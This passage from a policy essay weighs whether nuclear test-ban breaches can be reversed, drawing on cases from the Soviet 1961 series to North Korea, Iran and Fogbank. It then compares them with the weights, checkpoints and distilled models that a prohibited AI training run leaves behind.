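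Kennedy was defending a decision and may have made the danger sound more predictable than it was. Still, his dates suggest that the response was timely (D + R < H). The United States detected the Soviet tests almost immediately and began its own atmospheric tests in late April 1962, about eight months after the first explosion in the Soviet series. Kennedy's timetable put the danger at least two years away. The Soviet Union nevertheless kept what it had learned from its tests.

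### The American reply

The breach damaged mainly the Soviet Union's reputation, and only briefly. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the National Security Council on 27 February, less than four months after the series ended, that Moscow did not seem to be suffering greatly from the public indignation. "Memory was short in these matters," the minutes record. Iklé had predicted this a year earlier.

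Kennedy's more substantial response was to test. He authorised underground tests on 5 September 1961, four days after the first Soviet explosion, and announced on 2 November that preparations for atmospheric tests would begin. He did not make a final decision on whether to hold them until scientists had assessed the Soviet series and officials had reviewed each proposed American test.

Bundy sorted the proposed tests into three kinds. Confidence tests would check that existing warheads and missiles worked, and he thought these did not justify a new series on their own. Development tests would produce lighter warheads with the same yield, so that a missile could also carry decoys to confuse Soviet defences. He considered effects tests the most important, because they would show what a nuclear explosion high in the air did to radar, radio and other warheads. The Soviet Union had set off explosions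 at high altitude that autumn, one of them more than 100 miles up. Minutes of a White House (1962) meeting on 2 February record that two American high-altitude experiments in 1958 had weak instruments and produced incomplete data.

American scientists therefore wanted to answer the questions that Soviet results might already have answered, rather than repeat the Soviet programme, in case a future missile defence made American missiles useless. Kennedy told the public that the existing data had been "analyzed and re-analyzed" and that nothing more could be learned from them. The laboratories went on finding uses for old test records for decades, which suggests that he overstated this, but reanalysis could not supply measurements that nobody had taken.

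Bundy acknowledged that many of the experts, though not all, thought a technological standstill would be safe enough even after the Soviet test series. He asked why the United States could not prepare to test and wait to see whether the Soviets tested again. The British scientist William Penney had given Kennedy the answer he found most persuasive, which was that first-rate scientists in an open society would not keep their minds on experiments that might never happen. Large laboratories could not stay on alert for another country's breach either. The United States would then be less prepared for a second surprise than it had been for the first.

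Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, was still willing to give up American tests in exchange for a complete and effective ban. He and Harold Brown, the Pentagon's head of research, thought the country would be safer with one, but the Joint Chiefs disagreed. McNamara and Brown could hardly have thought this if they believed the 1961 series had already tipped the balance. They objected to letting the Soviet Union prepare in secret and test again whenever it liked.

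Bundy expected the American tests held in response to produce about a third as much fallout as the Soviet series, and Kennedy said publicly that he regretted putting even one more person's health at risk. Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, thought restraint might have won over neutral governments, but in the end he did not oppose the tests.

The reply also could not restore the American lead of July 1961, which Panofsky's panel had expected to disappear if both sides tested. A round of testing on each side could prevent a Soviet lead while still giving the Soviet Union much of what it wanted. The United States did not catch up in the largest weapons, and its designers never tested anything bigger than Castle Bravo. In July 1963, McCone, the director of central intelligence, warned in *Draft Memorandum From Director of Central Intelligence McCone to Secretary of Defense*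 (1963) that a test ban would preserve a Soviet lead in weapons of 13 to 100 megatons. He was describing a disadvantage of the ban, and other officials saw less military use for such bombs.

### The second Soviet series

Soviet testing resumed on 1 August 1962 and continued until 25 December. The United States was also testing by then, so this series broke no moratorium. It was 50% larger than the 1961 series, with 66 tests, 20 of them above one megaton. American assessments of its value differ sharply from those of the 1961 series, and the two sets of assessments are easily confused.

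By early October the Soviet Union had exploded about 30 devices, and the Foreign Weapons Evaluation Group (1962) suspected that some were designs from before 1961. In February 1963 the NSAM 205 Committee found considerable progress in one part of the range below a megaton, but judged the advances "not of major significance" for Soviet military capabilities. It also saw nothing radical in two devices of 6 and 26 megatons.

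In August the NSAM 205 Committee reached a similar conclusion about the small fission weapons. Soviet designers now had a flexible family of light, boosted warheads with yields from about 2 to 15 kilotons, but the committee thought these advances did "not significantly alter" Soviet military capabilities. Eight other tests involved inefficient unboosted devices that hardly seemed worth developing so late in the programme. Five more looked like failed thermonuclear tests or, in one or two cases, mock-ups. The committee acknowledged that some very small tests could have escaped detection, and several of its debris samples were too poor to use.

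The first 44 tests may have already answered the most valuable questions, which would partly explain the contrast. If so, governments that stop a violator's second series will prevent less learning than the number of explosions suggests. But the two verdicts are not quite comparable, because a design can be a technical advance without changing who would win a war. Bethe's panel described what Soviet scientists knew about thermonuclear weapons, whereas the committee assessed what difference the new results made to Soviet forces.

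The Limited Test Ban Treaty followed in August 1963. Burr and Montford (2003), who edited a National Security Archive collection of documents on the treaty, trace both the end of the moratorium and the treaty's shape to pressure for testing on both sides. The treaty moved Soviet and American tests underground, but each country kept everything it had learned from atmospheric tests.

### India in 1974 and 1998

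India's first test, on 18 May 1974, did not break any treaty India had joined. It was not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which it had joined, allowed underground explosions. But the plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and the United States had supplied the reactor's heavy water. India described the test as a peaceful explosion. The Canadian government did not accept this and cut off nuclear cooperation. Exporting countries then formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, to stop buyers from turning civilian technology into weapons.

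These measures slowed India's civilian nuclear programme and cost it money, but its scientists kept what they had learned about setting off a plutonium device. When India tested again 24 years later, in 1998, its scientists described one of the devices as a lighter development of the 1974 design.

On 11 May 1998 India announced that it had exploded three devices at once: a thermonuclear device of about 45 kilotons, a fission device and a much smaller one. It exploded two more small devices two days later. These tests were not a breach in the sense used here either, because India had refused to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and the Security Council did not demand an end to its tests until June. But they triggered an American law that required the president to impose sanctions on India. The United States stopped most aid, arms sales and government credit, and opposed loans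 from the World Bank. Japan froze new lending.

Washington began to relax these penalties in July 1998, two months after the first explosions, when Congress exempted credits for American farm exports. President Clinton waived several other sanctions that November. President George W. Bush lifted the rest on 22 September 2001, three years and four months after the explosions, when he wanted help from India and Pakistan following the attacks of 11 September. Iklé had expected sanctions to wear away like this. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had been created because of India's first test, went further and exempted India from its main restriction on nuclear trade.

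On the day of the first explosions, the Indian government announced that the tests had provided data for designing weapons of different yields and for different delivery systems. It also expected the tests to lead to reliable computer simulation, which experiments without a nuclear yield could support. India then declared a moratorium. In 2009 the head of its Atomic Energy Commission, Anil Kakodkar, maintained that India could build weapons of up to about 200 kilotons without testing again.

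Whether the data can support that claim depends largely on how well the thermonuclear device worked. Terry Wallace, an American seismologist, estimated from the ground motion that the three explosions of 11 May had released only 10 to 15 kilotons in total, against an official figure of nearly 60. Indian scientists answered that simultaneous explosions and the local rock had weakened the signal, and that chemical analysis of the debris supported their figure. In 2009 K. Santhanam, who had coordinated the defence scientists' part in the tests, said that the thermonuclear device had fallen well short of its design yield. He wanted India to keep the right to test. The leaders of the 1998 programme rejected his account.

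Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since Santhanam was arguing against India's signing the test ban and his opponents were defending their own work. Outsiders cannot settle the matter without India's records. The data a state keeps after a penalty are only as useful as the test that produced them. If Santhanam is right, India still learned something from a disappointing result, but it lacks a proven thermonuclear design, and 200 kilotons would be far outside its tested range.

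### Pakistan in 1998

Pakistan followed India on 28 and 30 May, announcing six explosions. It belonged to neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the 1996 test ban. Seismologists again estimated lower yields than the government claimed, about 9 to 12 kilotons for the first day and 4 to 6 for the second. American officials had long believed that Pakistan possessed a Chinese weapon design. If so, it needed only to check a design someone else had developed.

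The sanctions hurt Pakistan more than India because Pakistan was short of foreign currency and depended on international lenders. On the day of its first tests, it froze foreign-currency accounts to stop depositors from withdrawing their money. But the United States did not want a nuclear-armed state to go bankrupt, and its November 1998 waiver allowed an IMF rescue. Pakistan kept its test results through the crisis and has not tested since. By early 2025, it had about 170 nuclear warheads and India about 180, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

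Pakistan's case is a problem for anyone who would rely on heavier penalties. A government with a weaker economy is easier to punish, but its creditors also have more reason to fear the effects of the penalties.

### North Korea from 2006 to 2017

North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, though some governments dispute whether its withdrawal was valid. It had agreed with South Korea in 1992 that neither would test nuclear weapons. After North Korea's first test, the Security Council passed Resolution 1718, which forbade further tests and made the legal position much clearer. The next five tests all violated a binding resolution, and the Council responded to each with a new resolution.

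| Test | Usual estimates of yield, in kilotons | Resolution that followed | Days from test to resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | Under 1 | 1718 | 5 |
| 25 May 2009 | 2 to 5 | 1874 | 18 |
| 12 February 2013 | 6 to 16 | 2094 | 23 |
| 6 January 2016 | 6 to 10 | 2270 | 56 |
| 9 September 2016 | 10 to 25 | 2321 | 82 |
| 3 September 2017 | 100 to 300 | 2375 | 8 |

The estimates vary because analysts do not know exactly how deep each device was buried, and a deeper explosion of the same size shakes the surface less. Even so, yields clearly rose, and the last test was more than a hundred times as powerful as the first.

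North Korea's 2006 device probably did not work as intended. The country had reportedly told China to expect about 4 kilotons. Its scientists could examine what went wrong, and the 2009 test convinced most outside specialists that they had a working basic design. The 2013 explosion was larger, and North Korea claimed the device was smaller and lighter.

In January 2016 North Korea claimed to have tested a hydrogen bomb. Few independent analysts believed this, because the yield was low, but some thought the device might have used boosting. After the test of September 2016, Siegfried Hecker, a former Los Alamos director who had visited North Korean nuclear facilities several times, judged it prudent to assume that the country had warheads small enough for its short-range missiles and perhaps for medium-range ones. The explosion in September 2017 was big enough for a true thermonuclear weapon,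 although specialists could not rule out a very large boosted device. Nobody outside North Korea has been able to confirm how any of these devices was built.

The penalties grew heavier over the same eleven years. Early resolutions focused on weapons, nuclear materials and luxury goods. By the end of 2017 the Council had banned North Korea's exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles, and sharply limited its fuel imports. These sanctions seriously damaged the economy and may have made the weapons programme slower and more expensive, but they did not stop the tests. Each test could build on the ones before it.

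On 20 April 2018 Kim Jong Un told his party's Central Committee that North Korea no longer needed to test nuclear weapons or long-range missiles. He said the country had finished developing its nuclear weapons and the test site had served its purpose. The announcement was convenient because he was about to meet the presidents of South Korea and the United States, and could offer as a concession an end to tests he claimed not to need. In May his government blew up tunnel entrances at the site in front of foreign journalists.

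North Korea has carried out no known nuclear test since, which is consistent with his claim but doesn't prove it. It has kept making warheads, and the Stockholm institute estimates that it had assembled about 50 by early 2025. In 2023 it displayed a small new warhead for battlefield weapons, and specialists disagree about whether its past tests are enough to trust that design. Satellite pictures from 2022 showed workers reopening one of the test tunnels. Closing the tunnels had been North Korea's most visible concession, but it could dig them out again, and it had never offered to give up its test data.

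Resolution 1718 is unusual because the Council asked for reversal, ordering North Korea to abandon its nuclear weapons and programmes in a "complete, verifiable and irreversible manner". Inspectors could check whether North Korea had taken its warheads apart, but not whether it had given up its test results. Political support for the demand has also weakened. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, complained in February 2026 that Russia now called the North Korean programme a "closed issue".

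### The allegation against China

DiNanno made that complaint in a speech to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 6 February 2026. In the same speech, he accused China of having carried out nuclear explosive tests, "including preparing for tests with designated yields in the hundreds of tons" (DiNanno, 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). He said that "China conducted one such yield producing nuclear test on June 22 of 2020", and that the Chinese military had used decoupling, which means muffling an explosion in a cavity, because it recognised that the tests violated its commitments.

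The wording leaves it unclear whether the 2020 explosion had a yield of hundreds of tons. Liang's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (2026) treats the test and the preparations as separate claims and associates the yield with the preparations. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM, describes an alleged test of "very low yield". China declared a moratorium in 1996, so a test in 2020 would have broken it.

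China's foreign ministry dismissed the accusations as "outright lies", as AFP's *China rejects US claims of secret nuclear tests* (2026) reported, and accused Washington of inventing an excuse to resume its own tests. Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty organisation in Vienna, said that the monitoring network had detected no event with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) highlighted his statement when its ambassador in Vienna rejected the charge a few days later.

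Floyd's statement does not clear China, because the network might well miss an explosion of this kind. If a 300-ton test took place in a cavity in hard rock that muffled it by a factor of 20 to 40, it would look like an explosion of 7.5 to 15 tons. The formula for hard rock gives a magnitude of 2.3 to 2.6, and the network's main stations, as they stood in 2007, detected only one explosion in ten at magnitude 3.0. This calculation shows only that the network would probably detect nothing whether or not China tested, so it does not support the accusation either.

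The allegation is unproven, and the US government has not published evidence that would let outsiders judge it. PISM noted in February that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the allegation, though it fitted earlier speculation by independent experts.

If the public accusation is true, it came more than five and a half years after the explosion. American agencies may have known sooner, but other governments could not respond to a test they had not heard of, and Chinese designers would have had the results the whole time. In the same speech, DiNanno quoted Iklé's 1961 article and linked the alleged Russian and Chinese tests to Trump's order to test "on an equal basis". Kennedy also chose to respond with tests in 1962, but he was responding to explosions that the Soviet government had announced itself.

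## Whether weapons knowledge can be offset, contained or lost

Kennedy answered the Soviet tests with tests of his own, but a government that catches another state testing has other choices. It can try to stop the tester from turning its results into weapons, take away the material those weapons would need, or wait for the people who understand the results to grow old. Together, these options are the best argument that a test breach is recoverable.

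### From test results to usable weapons

Test results are dangerous only if a state uses them to build weapons, and that takes much more than knowledge. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, lists what a country needs to become a nuclear power. The list includes physicists and computing power, but also enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, money and institutions able to manage a large construction project.

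Fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction, is usually the largest expense of a nuclear weapons program. According to the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), 45,000 people were building the wartime American project's plutonium reactors at Hanford at the peak, while the technical staff of Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, grew to about 3,000. The National Research Council thought in 2012 that the difficulty of obtaining fissile material was at least as great a barrier as the limits a test ban would impose.

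Problems with delivery systems can delay even experienced nuclear powers. When the Council's committee wrote its report, Russia and China had both possessed hydrogen bombs for more than forty years. Yet Russia's first Borey-class submarine was in service without its missiles, after failed tests and other technical trouble. China's first Jin-class submarine appeared ready, but its missile still had problems.

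Other governments can watch for these steps and sometimes block them. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, missile flights are visible, and suppliers can refuse to sell. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras from Western companies for its weapons programme, but authorities abroad intercepted some of the precision electrical equipment it wanted for detonators.

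The National Research Council also judged that the United States would probably not have to resume testing in response to hidden tests by Russia and China, the states most capable of them, or to simple weapons that a newcomer might build without testing. If Russia fielded new low-yield battlefield weapons and Washington wanted something comparable to offset them, American designers could very likely supply it from past US test experience, without new tests.

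However, the committee was writing about small, hidden tests. It expected a return to full-yield testing to create new strategic threats, and it left open whether the United States would then have to test as well. It was also writing about a country that had conducted more than a thousand tests. South Korea and Japan have no test archives, so neither could answer a neighbour's test in this way, and both would have to rely on an American promise.

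The argument is weakest for states that already have fissile material. The committee itself observed that India, Pakistan and perhaps North Korea had developed forces that were militarily significant, at least in their regions, with only a few tests that they made no attempt to hide. All three had a source of fissile material before they tested, so they had already completed the most expensive step.

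Test data can also reduce the amount of material a state needs. In March 1958, a National Security Council working group under the physicist Hans Bethe reported that the United States could already make smaller warheads by using more fissile material in each one. But the country wanted large numbers of them for air defence and missiles, which might take an unreasonable amount of material unless further tests showed designers how to use less. An American designer quoted by MacKenzie said boosting was mainly responsible for a hundredfold increase in the efficiency of fission weapons since 1945.

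If a series of tests lets a state use 40 per cent less material in each warhead, the state can make two-thirds more warheads from the same stockpile. A limit on material therefore restrains the state less after the tests than before.

Production and delivery mostly help by lengthening H, the time before the tester's gain does harm, which makes a timely response more likely. The United States can also use its archive to offset that gain, an option few other countries have.

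### Iran's uranium and its centrifuge research

Governments can also deal with a state's material and its knowledge separately, as they tried to do with Iran. The dispute there is about knowledge of enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope used in weapons. Iran has carried out no known nuclear test, and engineers do not learn how a bomb performs by building a better centrifuge. Inspectors measured Iran's uranium for years, which makes it easier to see what would remain once the uranium was gone.

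Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran accepted a limit of 300 kilograms on its stock of low-enriched uranium and shipped about 11 tonnes to Russia. It put roughly two-thirds of its centrifuges into monitored storage and accepted limits on research into more advanced ones. A limit on research works only if it comes before the experiments, because the knowledge they produce can't be removed afterwards as uranium can.

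President Trump took the United States out of the agreement in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in July 2019. Whether this was a breach is open to dispute, because the agreement was a political commitment rather than a treaty, and Iran maintained that the American withdrawal entitled it to respond. By April 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, which is technically close to the roughly 90 per cent that weapons designers prefer.

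Talks on restoring the agreement began that month. Iran could again ship the uranium abroad or dilute it, but diplomats had no equivalent way to undo the research. Britain, France and Germany protested to the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that Iran's work on advanced centrifuges was giving it irreversible knowledge. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said in 2021 that Iran could not simply return to where it had been in 2015, although a deal could keep its activities below the old limits.

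Analysts usually measure the effect by breakout time, the time a state would need to enrich enough uranium for one weapon, not counting the time to build the weapon. American officials put Iran's breakout time at two to three months before the 2015 agreement and about a year under it. In early 2023 a senior Pentagon official put it at about 12 days.

Much of that fall came from the growing stockpile, which Iran could have given up. Around the end of 2021, American officials reportedly concluded that even a restored agreement would leave Iran's breakout time well under a year. That estimate shows the effect of Iran's knowledge more clearly, because it assumes the surplus uranium had been removed.

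A simplified calculation shows how knowledge could have this effect. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units, and it takes about 5,000 of them to turn natural uranium into enough material for one weapon. The 2015 agreement left Iran operating 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges. If each does 0.9 units a year, producing that material takes about 13 months. If Iran can also build 1,000 newer machines that each do five units a year, and has them running three months after it decides to break out, the time falls to just under eight months.

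The figures for the newer machines are assumptions, but the saving of about five months does not depend on Iran having kept any enriched uranium or advanced centrifuges, as long as its engineers can make the centrifuges again quickly. In practice Iran might also have hidden or stored some parts, and outsiders would find it hard to tell how much of the saving came from those parts and how much from what its engineers had learned.

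In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites. The IAEA estimated that Iran then had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, and months later inspectors still could not verify what had happened to it. Shortly after the strikes, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told CBS that Iran could have some centrifuges running again within months, and that nobody could undo the knowledge it had. Israel had also killed at least 14 Iranian nuclear scientists, according to one of its ambassadors, presumably because it believed that some of the programme's knowledge existed mainly in their heads.

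Iran's uranium shows that governments can reverse a build-up of nuclear material, at least while inspectors have access. Removing the uranium gives other governments more time to respond to the programme as a whole, but the research reduces some of that added time.

A test-ban violator would be harder to contain. It must already have had enough fissile material for at least one device, and no state that has openly tested a nuclear weapon has yet given up its material.

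### The case that weapons knowledge can die out

Neither approach removes knowledge, but time might. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, challenged the common view that nobody can uninvent the bomb. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Some knowledge is explicit, which means that people can write it down and others can copy it. The rest is tacit. It consists of skill and judgement that nobody has put fully into words, and perhaps nobody could.
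2. People acquire tacit knowledge by working beside someone who has it, or by repeating the original trial and error. If nobody practises a skill and nobody new learns it, it disappears.
3. Designing and building nuclear weapons takes tacit as well as explicit knowledge.
4. If this work stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, part of the necessary knowledge would therefore vanish even if every document survived.
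5. A state that wanted the weapons again would have to reinvent them, and could not simply copy the old ones.

MacKenzie and Spinardi give riding a bicycle as an everyday example of a tacit skill. Few people would dispute that such skills exist, and most of the evidence in the fuller version, published in *Knowing Machines*, concerns whether weapons work depends on them.

By April 1943 physicists had worked out the basic idea of an atomic bomb, and some thought the rest would be easy once they had the fissile material. Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, had supposed that about six people could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory allowed for 43 scientists, assistants and secretaries, but within three years the technical staff was about 70 times that number. Much of the extra work was practical, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles.

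MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired nuclear weapons laboratory staff. Designers told them that a newcomer with the right training in physics still needed five years to become useful. One designer had tried to write the craft down in a classified textbook but failed because, he said, "It's too dynamic." By one estimate, the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. Production workers had similar skills. In one metal-bonding process, no instrument matched the human eye at spotting when a surface was clean.

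Copying an existing bomb was also hard. Soviet scientists had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but still took four years to reproduce it, slightly longer than the original project. Britain needed five years, even though more than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Its engineers could not stop the explosive castings from shrinking unevenly, so they filled the gaps with adhesive tape. Pakistan reportedly took several years to master a design that China had already tested.

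The paper acknowledges most of the weaknesses in this evidence. The Soviet and British programmes had to produce fissile material and design a bomb, so nobody can tell how long the design work alone would have taken. Designers who were fighting a test ban had a reason to stress the importance of their own judgement, although the minority who favoured a ban did not deny it. Most of those interviewed had worked on sophisticated weapons, and a crude one might need much less skill. Tacit knowledge also seems to matter less for the step from a fission bomb to a hydrogen bomb, since three of the four countries that followed the United States made that step faster than the United States did.

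The argument applies to test data because people have to interpret the records. One designer explained that a test measurement adds up everything that happened over a short period, so several models may fit it equally well. Some of those models would make badly wrong predictions about another weapon. Experienced designers develop a sense of which models to trust, and even a complete archive would be less useful without them.

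### How the United States lost and recovered Fogbank

The United States has since lost a weapons skill by accident. Fogbank is a material in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles, and its composition is secret. Workers at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it in the 1980s. The production building then stood idle and by 1993 was due for decommissioning, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, decided to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank.

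GAO's *NNSA and DOD Need to More Effectively Manage the Stockpile Life Extension* (2009), by the auditors of the US Congress, found that NNSA had kept few records of how to make Fogbank and that almost everyone who knew had retired or left. NNSA built a new plant and allowed two years for its staff to relearn the process, but the plant opened about a year late. In March 2007 the final batches turned out to be faulty. An emergency effort did not fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed by a year, to September 2008.

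The trouble with Fogbank cost $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million to develop a substitute and $24 million to keep the assembly plant ready during the delay. The agency had considered a substitute in 2000 but abandoned the idea because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. An internal review of an earlier warhead programme had warned that such confidence was often misplaced.

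Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* reproduces Los Alamos's own account of how the skill was recovered. The modern process cleaned one ingredient more thoroughly than the original process had, which removed an impurity that the finished material needed. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so even complete notes from the 1980s might not have mentioned it. This supports MacKenzie and Spinardi's claim that copying can fail, and goes a little further, because no retired worker could have supplied the missing fact either.

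It is less certain how much of the delay came from lost skill. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which supports nuclear reductions, read the GAO report as showing that poor planning and management contributed at least as much. The auditors found that the plant opened about a year late, which was almost exactly the length of the warhead's delay. If it had opened on time, the staff might have solved the chemistry on schedule.

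Fogbank shows that a skill can be lost in less than twenty years, and that a rich state can recover it in about eight without a nuclear test. The recovery cost a small part of the total for a programme that was never estimated at less than $2 billion.

The test data survived throughout. The Navy preferred Fogbank to a substitute because of its "proven nuclear test record", although nobody could make the material at the time. In 2000 Los Alamos could not show with its computer models that the substitute would behave the same way. By 2007 the models had improved enough to give designers more confidence in it, so the recorded knowledge was becoming more useful even while the manufacturing skill was missing.

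### South Africa after dismantlement

President F. W. de Klerk decided to end South Africa's nuclear weapons programme soon after he took office in 1989. Engineers took apart the six finished weapons and an incomplete seventh, and the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. Officials destroyed the design documents before de Klerk revealed the programme to parliament in March 1993. IAEA inspectors later checked the uranium accounts and watched workers make the test shafts in the Kalahari desert unusable.

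South Africa has come closer than any other state to reversing its own nuclear programme, but it had little test data to lose because its simple weapons needed no tests. It shredded its documents, but that would not stop a competent industrial country from building that kind of weapon again. The shredding also left inspectors with fewer records against which to check former officials' accounts.

South Africa kept other things that would help it build weapons again. It still has a nuclear power station, and MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that civilian nuclear work teaches many of the skills a weapons programme needs. It also kept roughly 200 kilograms of highly enriched uranium under international safeguards, enough for several weapons. Watching that uranium would do more to prevent a new South African programme than relying on the missing documents.

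The people kept their skills too. In 2007 Gerhard Wisser, a German engineer living in South Africa whose company had worked for the old enrichment programme, pleaded guilty to charges that included helping to supply enrichment equipment for Libya. This was again knowledge of enrichment rather than weapon design, but it was still in demand abroad more than a decade after the programme ended.

South Africa ended its nuclear weapons program completely, and its government has shown no wish to rebuild the weapons. An engineer who was 30 when de Klerk took office is now 67, and most of those who made the weapons must have retired by now. If their tacit knowledge is disappearing, the loss has taken more than a generation, even under these conditions.

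### What a halt does to a laboratory

The National Security Council working group of 1958 thought a much faster decline was possible. It expected the effect of a test ban on the American weapons laboratories to depend largely on whether the staff believed the ban would last. If they thought it was temporary, they could do considerable work and build up a stock of ideas to test later, but if they thought it was permanent, the weapons groups "would certainly deteriorate rapidly".

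Weapons knowledge may not take decades to decay. Good scientists may leave within a few years if they see no future in their work, long before the last of them retires. Penney made much the same point to Kennedy four years later.

But the group's distinction favours a violator. A state that breaks a ban shows its scientists that testing may resume, so they have good reason to stay and prepare for the next series, while scientists in states that keep the ban have less. If the ban survives the breach, laboratories in the states that obeyed it may decline first.

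The laboratories have also fared better since 1958 than the group feared. American scientists kept working through the moratorium that began that autumn. During the halt that began in 1992 and has lasted 34 years, the number of experienced designers fell, but the government gave the laboratories new work maintaining old warheads and simulating explosions. A government that knows its weapons skills can fade will pay to keep them. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes in its magazine how one of its divisions preserves and shares weapons knowledge, and how the laboratory is changing the way it teaches the subject.

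MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument applies in full only if a state stops designing and making weapons as well as testing them. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not done so. Without tests their designers may become less sure of new weapons, but they can keep practising most of their other skills on weapons they already trust. The 1958 group also assumed that the Soviet Union would learn American secrets through leaks and espionage during a ban, so knowledge that fades in one country may survive in another.

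*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie 2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of making disarmament last. The state must also dismantle the institutions and materials of its weapons programme, and change what nuclear weapons mean to the people who run it. It has to want this for a long time, and a government that has just carried out a forbidden test does not. Its rivals can hardly wait two generations for its designers' knowledge to be lost.

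Of these processes, only decay removes knowledge a state already has, so it comes closest to reversal. But it is slow and partial, and it leaves the recorded data in place. MacKenzie and Spinardi claimed less for it than the word "uninvention" suggests. They compared the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows a process down. After a long enough halt, they thought, a state might need so much time and effort to rebuild its arsenal that other governments could detect the attempt before it succeeded. Even then, the practical benefit would be a better chance for those governments to respond in time.

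## The weights a prohibited training run leaves behind

Weapons skills fade when the people who hold them retire, and even complete test records need experienced designers to interpret them. Model weights are the product itself rather than information about how to build one, so people can use them without a designer's experience. The file does not decay, so a computer that loads it in twenty years will run the same model.

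### Copying and running the model

The trillion weights in the worked case fill 2 terabytes, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. A 10-gigabit-per-second link can transfer them in 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. The training run took 145 days, nearly 8,000 times as long. Someone without a fast link could carry the weights out on a portable drive.

Using the model also takes much less computation than training it. The model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer multiplies every weight by some number and adds the result to a running total. That takes 2 FLOP per weight, or 2 × 10¹² for the whole model. The training run used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough to produce about 250 trillion tokens.

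Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight for each token of data, because the computer must also calculate how to adjust the weights. By that rule of thumb, the developer trained the model on about 83 trillion tokens, and the same chips could generate three times as much text in another 145 days. In practice they would generate less, because chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. But many large models use only some of their weights for each token, so they need less computation to run than this estimate suggests.

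A state that has just tested a warhead design must still build the weapon and a missile to carry it, which gives other governments time to respond. But a developer can use a model the day it finishes training, before inspectors reach the site.

However, a newly trained model is not always ready to use. Developers usually train this "base model" further so that it follows instructions and uses tools well. Some harms also require more than text. For example, someone with a recipe for a pathogen still needs a laboratory to make it. The delay between training and harm is shortest in computer crime, where the model can write the attack and carry it out.

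### Saved versions and fine-tuned descendants

The violator is also likely to have more than one version of the model. Developers save the weights at intervals during training so that they can resume after a hardware failure instead of starting again. If the developer in the worked case saved them once a day, it would end with 145 versions, taking up 290 terabytes. The version from day 130 would be the product of nine-tenths of the run's computation. If inspectors had stopped the run on day 60, the developer would still have had a version produced with about 41 per cent of the computation, and could have tried to resume training elsewhere.

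Developers can also fine-tune a finished model by training it further on a smaller set of data. Adjusting every weight produces a second complete model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which uses fewer computing resources, leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small correction to each table of weights. For a table of 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, which holds 100 million numbers, a rank-8 correction is two thin tables holding 160,000 numbers in total. A developer can therefore store hundreds of variants in little more space than one model takes up. The corrections are useless without the original weights, but the developer can permanently merge them into those weights and then delete the original file.

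### Models distilled from its outputs

A developer can use distillation to pass part of a model's ability to another model that shares none of its weights. The second model may have a different size, structure and owner, and erasing the original does not affect it. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, American companies have invested heavily in protecting their weights from theft, but distillation bypasses those defences.

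Much of the public evidence on large-scale distillation comes from companies that accuse their rivals of it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google and OpenAI made similar complaints that month, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks.

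By September Anthropic was naming seven Chinese laboratories. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, which overlaps with the period covered by the June accusation. At its peak, according to Anthropic, the campaign collected nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Alibaba allegedly made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer and used the transcripts to train its own Qwen models.

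Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI accused Moonshot on 30 September of distilling OpenAI's models on a wide scale. OpenAI linked related activity to more than 15,000 users and traced a core group of them to people connected with Moonshot. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* describes a later allegation, based on anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on OpenAI's flagship model to train their newest models. Nobody has published account records or training data that would establish this.

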